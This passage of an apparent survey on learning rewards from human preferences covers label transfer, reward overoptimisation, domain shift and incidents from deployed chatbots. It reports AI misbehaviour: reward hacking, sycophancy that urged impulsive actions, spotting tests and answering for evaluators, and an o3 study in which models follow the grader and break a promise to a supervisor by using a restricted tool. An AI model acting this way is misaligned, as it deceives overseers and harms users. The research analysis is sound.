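New tasks usually need new human comparisons, but Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) try to reuse comparisons from an old task in *PEARL*. Their method starts with a few labelled runs of the old task, such as pressing a button, and unlabelled runs of a new task, such as opening a window. The robot must be able to make the same movements in both tasks.

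PEARL begins by matching runs of the old task to runs of the new one. Because it can't compare a button press with a window directly, it measures how much the runs differ from each other within each task and looks for the matching that best preserves those distances:

$$\min_T \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_{\text{old}}(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_{\text{new}}(y_j, y_{j'})\big|^2\; T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a run of the old task, $y_j$ is a run of the new one, and $T_{ij}$ is how strongly the two match. Matching the runs is like lining up two maps without place names using only the distances between towns.

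PEARL then transfers the preference labels from the button presses to the window runs. Suppose window run P matches a good button press with 80% of its weight and a bad one with 20%, and these shares are reversed for window run Q. The weight for P matching the good press and Q matching the bad one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the weight for the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so PEARL labels P as better.

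Distances alone aren't enough to identify the good runs. If each task has one good and one bad run, matching the good run in one task to the bad run in another fits the distances as well as the correct matching does. The method needs several runs that form a recognisable pattern, for example because good runs resemble each other more than random ones do.

Some of the new labels will be wrong, so the reward model predicts an average and a spread for each reward. Its training uses both the averages and values drawn at random from the predicted distributions, which makes it less sensitive to a single wrong label. A minimum spread stops the model from predicting almost no spread for every reward.

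Across ten pairs of tasks, 74.9% of the transferred labels were correct. Policies trained on them succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for policies trained on 100 to 1,000 labels from the new task itself. Without the allowance for label error, the success rate with transferred labels was 71.2%. The table shows five of the ten pairs.

| Old task | New task | Transferred labels that were correct | Success with transferred labels | Success with the new task's own labels |
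|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Open a window | 87.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Press a button | Close a door | 78.0% | 78.4% | 94.8% |
| Close a tap | Sweep a ball into a hole | 68.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Put a nut on a rod | Move a can | 70.0% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Put a nut on a rod | Lift a cube | 63.2% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

In the last row, policies did at least as well with 37% of the labels wrong as with correct ones. Results for that task varied by about 20 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result suggests that success rates depend only weakly on label quality.

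One reason may be that the policies learned from recordings that already contained useful behaviour. For four of the six new tasks, the recordings came from an agent that Liu and colleagues had trained with 2,000 to 8,000 simulated comparisons for that task. For the other two, they came from people operating the robot. The results show that PEARL can replace the labels for the reward model, but they don't show that it would work on a task that no person or agent had yet attempted.

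Labels also transferred less accurately between less similar tasks. Across the ten pairs, label accuracy correlated at −0.67 with a measure of the distance between the tasks.

### Matching situations by intent

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) matches new objects to those in a demonstration by what the person was trying to do. For example, someone who has shown a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class would expect it to pack modelling clay as well. Matching by appearance or name could miss the connection, because clay doesn't look like a paintbrush and "toothbrush" is a more similar name.

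GIFT gives a language model, GPT-4o, descriptions of behaviour that the person preferred and of other behaviour in the same scenes, and prompts it to state the intent behind the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets unfamiliar objects, the language model classifies each one as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. GIFT then applies the old reward function without retraining it, treating relevant objects like the paintbrush and irrelevant ones like clutter. In the experiments, the reward function was learned from demonstrations, but the method could also use one learned from comparisons.

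Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The robot had to carry a mug without passing over things that water would damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack with either art supplies or reading material, and put either valuables or electronics in a drawer. In the last two tasks, the right choice of objects depended on the intent.

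The researchers compared GIFT with matching objects by appearance, matching them by the wording of their descriptions, and a language model that matched them without being told the intent. GIFT predicted the preferred behaviour most often in every task, beating the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. Matching by appearance or wording led to mistakes such as treating a paper ring like a diamond ring. Even with the similarity cut-off that worked best on the test objects, these methods reduced one kind of error only by making more of another.

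The comparison with the language model that lacked the intent is the most informative because both methods had the same general knowledge, so GIFT's advantage must come from the examples of what the person preferred. But examples can fit more than one intent. If a person packs a paintbrush and watercolours, the intent could be "art supplies" or "painting supplies", and only the first includes clay. Theory predicts this kind of ambiguity for all learned rewards. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT cannot yet abstain when it is uncertain.

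Most of the evidence concerns predicted preferences rather than the behaviour of newly trained policies. In a small test with a physical arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone over moving unsuitable objects. The experiments also supplied a clean text description of every object, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to produce from its cameras.

### Simulated and real raters

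In most of these experiments, a program judged the behaviour using the true reward. This strengthens the main result of Tien and colleagues, because careless raters can't explain the spinning arm, but it makes positive results such as PEARL's less convincing, since they might not hold with human judgements.

Some researchers program simulated raters to make mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) lists the usual kinds: choosing partly at random, giving extra weight to the end of a clip, reversing a label by accident, skipping a question, and calling two similar clips equal. These are guesses about how people go wrong. The simulated raters also still judge clips by adding up rewards, an assumption that fitted people's choices less well than regret did in the delivery game of Knox and colleagues.

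*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated raters with real ones. Its method starts from about ten labelled pairs of video clips and spreads those labels to thousands of similar pairs. The human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier project, and those for the robot-arm tasks came from four people recruited from outside robotics. The first three rows of the table give normalised scores and the rest give success rates in per cent.

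| Task and recordings | Reward always zero | Simulated rater | Human raters | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, part expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 | 104.5 |
| Walker, early training | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Walker, part expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 | 109.9 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
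| Sweep into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 |

Replacing simulated labels with human ones lowered the average score from 78.6 to 75.5, and nearly all of the loss came from the walking robot. On one of the walking robot's two datasets, human labels led to a lower score than a reward of zero for everything, which amounts to copying the recordings. The change made almost no difference on the arm tasks. For another hopping dataset, Luu and colleagues used human labels throughout because simulated ones didn't work even in large numbers.

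A success rate needs a baseline because, as the column of zeros shows, a robot can open the door 60% of the time with no reward information. Learning from recordings is also a milder test than the one Tien and colleagues used, because the policy has less opportunity to discover behaviour such as spinning.

Luu and colleagues tested their method on a physical robot arm, using five human comparisons for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. When the reward model learned from the human comparisons alone, the arm succeeded in five of ten attempts on each task. That reward model had given high scores to part of a failed attempt to lift the banana.

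Human tests of this kind often use few raters, who may know the method well. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers themselves each gave 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes, and they describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) used 50 evaluators and separately analysed the 15 with the highest scores on cognitive tests, so readers can see how much a result depends on who does the judging.

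## What happens when a system is trained on learned preferences

Training a policy on a reward model itself causes distribution shift, because each training step makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly by mistake. The simulated arm that folded up and spun is an extreme case. In language models, researchers have measured quality rising and then falling as the policy moves further from its starting point.

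### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the trained policy and the starting one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty over the responses that the trained policy writes, and it is measured in nats. If the starting model gives 20 answers equally often and training makes it always give one of them, that answer becomes 20 times as likely, and the KL divergence is log 20, or 3.0 nats.

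For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence depends only on N:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With N = 16, this is log 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The response the reward model ranks highest becomes 16 times as likely, which accounts for log 16. The 15/16 is subtracted because winners further down the ranking gain less. The formula is exact if responses never tie. Otherwise it gives an upper bound, which is how *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents it. The divergence grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at N = 60,000.

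### Rising scores and falling quality

Plotting quality against KL divergence takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90% of these comparisons, optimised policies against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

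The proxy's score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values for both. Setting the slope to zero shows that quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-N sampling and where $\log d = a/b - 1$ for reinforcement learning.

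Suppose $a$ is 1.0 and $b$ is 0.25 for best-of-N sampling. Quality then peaks at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 148 draws, with a gain of 1.0 points. At $d = 4$ the gain is zero. Reinforcement learning loses its gain more slowly, since $d$ must reach 2.7 times its value at the peak before quality returns to its starting level.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. It can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers tried several alternatives before settling on it.

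### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. Selecting for higher scores would therefore still improve quality on average, but only by half as much as the score rises.

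Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length can lead the policy to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On this reading, noise lowers $a$, and $b$ reflects how badly the reward model generalises to the policy's new responses.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Four times as many new comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

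A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a reward model's faults better. The drift penalty also unexpectedly did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

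Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways that don't affect quality, such as its choice between synonyms, and these changes also add to the KL divergence. The improvement possible within a limit of 10 nats therefore depends on the method.

The formula for reinforcement learning can be used to estimate how much a developer gains by collecting new comparisons during training. If the developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and refits the reward model before each, the gain is $b\,d \log k$ larger than with one round. With $a$ at 1.0, $b$ at 0.25 and $d$ at 2, the gain is 1.65 points with one round and 2.35 with four. This assumes that every new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting one. The robot experiments of Tien and colleagues suggest that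 this assumption can fail.

The experiment's main weakness is its gold model. The experiment measures how well one network copies another, and both are versions of GPT-3, which may make copying easier. It also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. If labellers reward answers that merely look correct, the quality users experience could start to fall while the gold score is still rising.

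### What later work has changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to policies tuned directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data hardly distinguish Gao and colleagues' two formulas. Correcting for length during tuning did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

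A KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalising drift. KL divergence grew steadily without an immediate collapse in Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar values coincided with severe over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

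Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The developer can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

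Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and 1% of responses suit any one prompt. The limit on the gain stops rising at 8.7 nats of optimisation, where it is 4.2 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, it would stop rising at only 11.0 nats, where it would be 4.7 standard deviations. The amount of optimisation a dataset can support therefore grows with the logarithm of its size.

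To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root.

The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the quality of any other, so a reward model can't generalise to responses that nobody judged. Real reward models do generalise, as the experiments on transfer between datasets showed. The close fit is therefore better evidence that improvement slows in this way than that the proof correctly explains why. The formula also describes a limit that levels off. It doesn't predict how far quality falls if a developer keeps optimising, and the theorem of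 Huang and colleagues addresses that only for the worst case.

### Tuned policies outside their training domain

In these studies, the prompts stay much the same while the responses change. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, changed the prompts as well. They tuned two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on human preferences from one domain and tested them on another.

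They compared five tuning methods. PPO and GRPO use reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the policy on pairs of responses, KTO uses single responses marked as good or bad, and ORPO combines a preference term with ordinary training on the preferred responses. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

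The table shows how often another language model, GPT-5-nano, preferred the tuned Llama model's summaries to human-written ones. All tuning data came from Reddit.

| Tuning method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

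Karouzos and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap between the two columns, which is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO. They conclude that DPO and other methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons specialise too much in the training domain, while GRPO does not.

The news results support a milder conclusion. DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, and DPO's gap is wider only because it improved much more on Reddit. The untuned model also had a gap of 29 points, which means much of the difference existed before any preference training. PPO's gap is negative because it got worse on Reddit, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training.

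The gaps nearly disappeared when the shift was from engineering questions to cooking questions, partly because the judge tended to count engineering-style answers as helpful. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model tuned on engineering answers explained how the vegetables stop fat from burning and starting a fire. When the researchers prompted the judge to consider what cooks would expect, scores for models tuned only on engineering fell by 3 to 4 points.

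Safety transferred poorly. A Llama model tuned with GRPO on preferences about cybercrime gave safe responses to 44% of cybercrime prompts and 40% of prompts about violence, up from 38% and 33% before tuning.

#### Pseudo-labels and the loss of variety

The most effective remedy was *pseudo-labelling*, which replaces missing human preferences with artificial ones. A larger language model answers prompts from the new domain. Its answer is marked as preferred and the original human answer as rejected. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO all reached between 78% and 84% on news when trained with pseudo-labels. The GRPO model's safety score on violence rose from 40% to 96%.

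The teacher's better writing explains only part of the improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues instead used teacher-written summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's score on news rose from 58.1% to 62.9%. With teacher-written summaries of news, it reached 78.5%. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it, so a small sample from the new domain may be enough.

But these scores are weak evidence that the policies learned what people prefer. Every pseudo-label ranks a language model's summary above a human one, and in the test a language model judges whether the policy's summary is better than a human one. A policy could score well by adopting a style that language models rate highly. The researchers checked the judge against human annotators only on the question-answering task, where it agreed with them 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each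 other.

With some training methods, pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and scored how much their meanings differed. The score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labels, it fell to 0.07–0.08 for methods that learn from fixed data, but was 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football technology all opened with "The article discusses" and followed the same template. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's used this template, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect the repetition, and neither can a reward model that scores each response separately. People may care about variety across many responses, but comparisons between two answers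 to one prompt don't capture that preference.

### From one domain to many

Transfer can be much broader when the training rewards a general trait. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment with 15 such traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, each with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the chatbot cited earlier is real. A good response withdraws the claim and invents no new sources.

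The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safe and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

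In the most demanding version, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. Training without any health or science conversations also improved answers about health.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several other explanations. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and it did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The reward must therefore have mattered, not just the choice of conversations. The model trained on learned preferences also refused in 24% of responses on the safety tests, compared with 13% for the ordinary model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases where neither model refused.

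The researchers' explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and that rewarding honesty in one domain strengthens an honest character in every domain. Earlier studies found the reverse effect when training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly elsewhere. If the explanation is right, the tests are less independent of the training than their subjects suggest, because honesty about medicine and honesty about code may depend on the same trait. The researchers acknowledge this and regard it as part of their hypothesis.

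This result is evidence about how policies generalise, not how reward models do. Every training conversation came with its own criteria, so only the policy, not the grader, had to extend a preference from health to code. The criteria also came from the developers' view of good behaviour rather than from comparisons between responses, so the result may not apply to ordinary task preferences, such as a preference for short summaries.

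In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate OpenAI's results on open models, using their own artificial data because OpenAI has not released its training data. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. It improved in domains left out of training and on general safety tests, and it resisted prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that their data may not have been good enough to teach these models much, or that newer models had less room to improve.

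### Following the grader

A policy can also behave well throughout training because it has learned to predict what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the policy's responses, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. Suppose users want honest progress reports and the grader rewards such reports. A policy that writes what users want and a policy that writes what the grader rewards will produce the same reports and receive the same scores. They differ only when the grader makes mistakes, when responses aren't graded, or when the second policy predicts that the grader rewards something else.

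Learning to do whatever the grader will reward resembles shortcuts such as favouring long answers, but it is harder to remove. New training examples can penalise a preference for length, but a policy that correctly predicts the grader scores well on those examples too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a model on them. In one set, the documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming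 tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes comprehensions, users like loops}) - \text{rate}(\text{the reverse}),$$

where each rate is the share of programs that used comprehensions. If the first copy used them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that wrote from habit would have a gap near zero.

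The documents had to describe two parties with opposite wishes, because when they described only one in early trials, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. For example, a model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might use them because it assumes users like them too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because models often recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought an evaluator would approve of.

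To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

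They then applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. The gaps changed little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

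Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task it couldn't complete without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. If someone had tested the late-stage model only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it would have kept its promise 91% of the time and would have appeared to have learned to value honesty.

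These were versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The run also aimed to improve capabilities, and most of the graders in the documents checked code automatically, so it is still unclear whether training on a reward model learned from human comparisons has the same effect. The documents may also have influenced behaviour directly. Among the early-stage models, both sets made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because both discussed honesty so much.

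The pattern also does not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in both model and training, so this result does not show which difference matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such differences.

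Following the grader might also explain OpenAI's results on beneficial traits, because a model that had become better at recognising what safety graders reward would score higher on many unrelated tests, as OpenAI's did. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this with 16 tests based on real user traffic, which are harder to recognise as tests. Their model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all the tests. Measuring the grader gap before and after training on beneficial traits would be a more direct check. If the gap stayed small while the scores rose, the scores would be much better evidence that the model had learned the traits themselves.

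## Cases from deployed chatbots

Companies sometimes publish accounts of how a fault in training reached their chatbots' users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one of the most detailed, traces an odd habit in ChatGPT to a reward meant for a single optional personality.

### A reward for one personality

ChatGPT let users choose a personality called Nerdy, whose prompt told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded responses that fitted this style. The reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

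OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for "goblin" too. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI looked for the cause only when mentions rose further with GPT-5.4.

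The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the responses containing either word.

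This comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the scores, since responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Adding or removing only the mention of the creature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery, would have separated the two explanations. In either case, training on the reward would make mentions of goblins more common.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.08% without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but goblins would still be 100 times as common in Nerdy responses.

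Reused training data can strengthen such a habit. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A response that mentioned a goblin because of the Nerdy reward can then become an example for a later model. That model mentions goblins more often, and its responses may in turn become training data. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from this loop rather than directly from the Nerdy training.

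OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of such creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

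### Training on users' approval

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

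A modest change in the weights can reverse which response scores higher. Suppose a candid answer scores 6 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 7. If approval has 10% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 5.8 to 5.2, but at 30% the flattering answer leads by 5.6 to 5.4.

OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users, generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on both the trial and the reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the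 users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version was also too flattering, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI didn't return to an even earlier version because it wanted to keep the restored version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

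OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and offer some users an early trial. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between personalities. The Nerdy style later became one of the options.

A more accurate model of users' ratings would not have prevented the problem, because many users did approve of the flattering responses when they read them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) summarises three experiments with 2,405 participants that found a similar pattern. Advice that validated people's actions made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

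These experiments show that immediate approval can reward advice with bad effects. They don't show what people would choose after living with those effects, which a developer would need to know to train on long-term satisfaction. Users also differ in how much validation they want. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its default model with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder.

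### Tuning to one group of voters

In April 2025 Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on the voting site Chatbot Arena. The announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the Maverick that people could download.

The site's organisers, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They announced a change to their rules and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. According to AINews, Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental".

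The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model had reached second place in a benchmark ranking. The released version came 32nd when the organisers added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Voters seem to have liked the experimental version's style. The Decoder (2025) reports that its answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoji. In a separate analysis of its votes, Arena, as the organisers now call themselves, found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points on the site's scale. The experimental Maverick dropped in the rankings after a statistical adjustment for length, formatting, tone and emoji. Arena cautions that the analysis is observational, so cheerful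 answers may also have been better in ways that it did not measure.

Private testing may have raised scores as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies 27 versions that Meta tested on the site before the release, and criticises rules that let companies publish only their best result. The highest of 27 noisy scores will usually be too high even if all the versions are equally good. If chance shifts each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the highest will on average be about 10 points too high.

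Arena replied that votes cast after a release quickly remove this bias. It promised that if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes correct for luck but not for tuning to the voters' tastes, because they come from the same sort of voters.

The voters, who compared two answers on a website, may have been right about what they liked, but it is unknown whether people who use a chatbot for hours at work would like the same style. The gap between second and 32nd place shows how differently the two versions appealed to Arena's voters. It doesn't show which was better for other users, and outsiders couldn't test the experimental version to find out.

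### How far company reports can be trusted

OpenAI's reports show that these failures reached people on a very large scale, since about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the GPT-4o update. The reports can also reveal causes that outsiders couldn't have found, because only OpenAI could search its training data and reward scores.

The reports are much less informative about how often the failures occurred. A rise of 175% could mean that mentions of goblins went from 4 per million responses to 11, or from 4 per hundred to 11. OpenAI's two statements on GPT-4o give no rate of sycophantic responses before or after the update. Users' complaints can't be used to estimate the rate, since nobody knows how many conversations went well. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of such habits in the newest chatbots.

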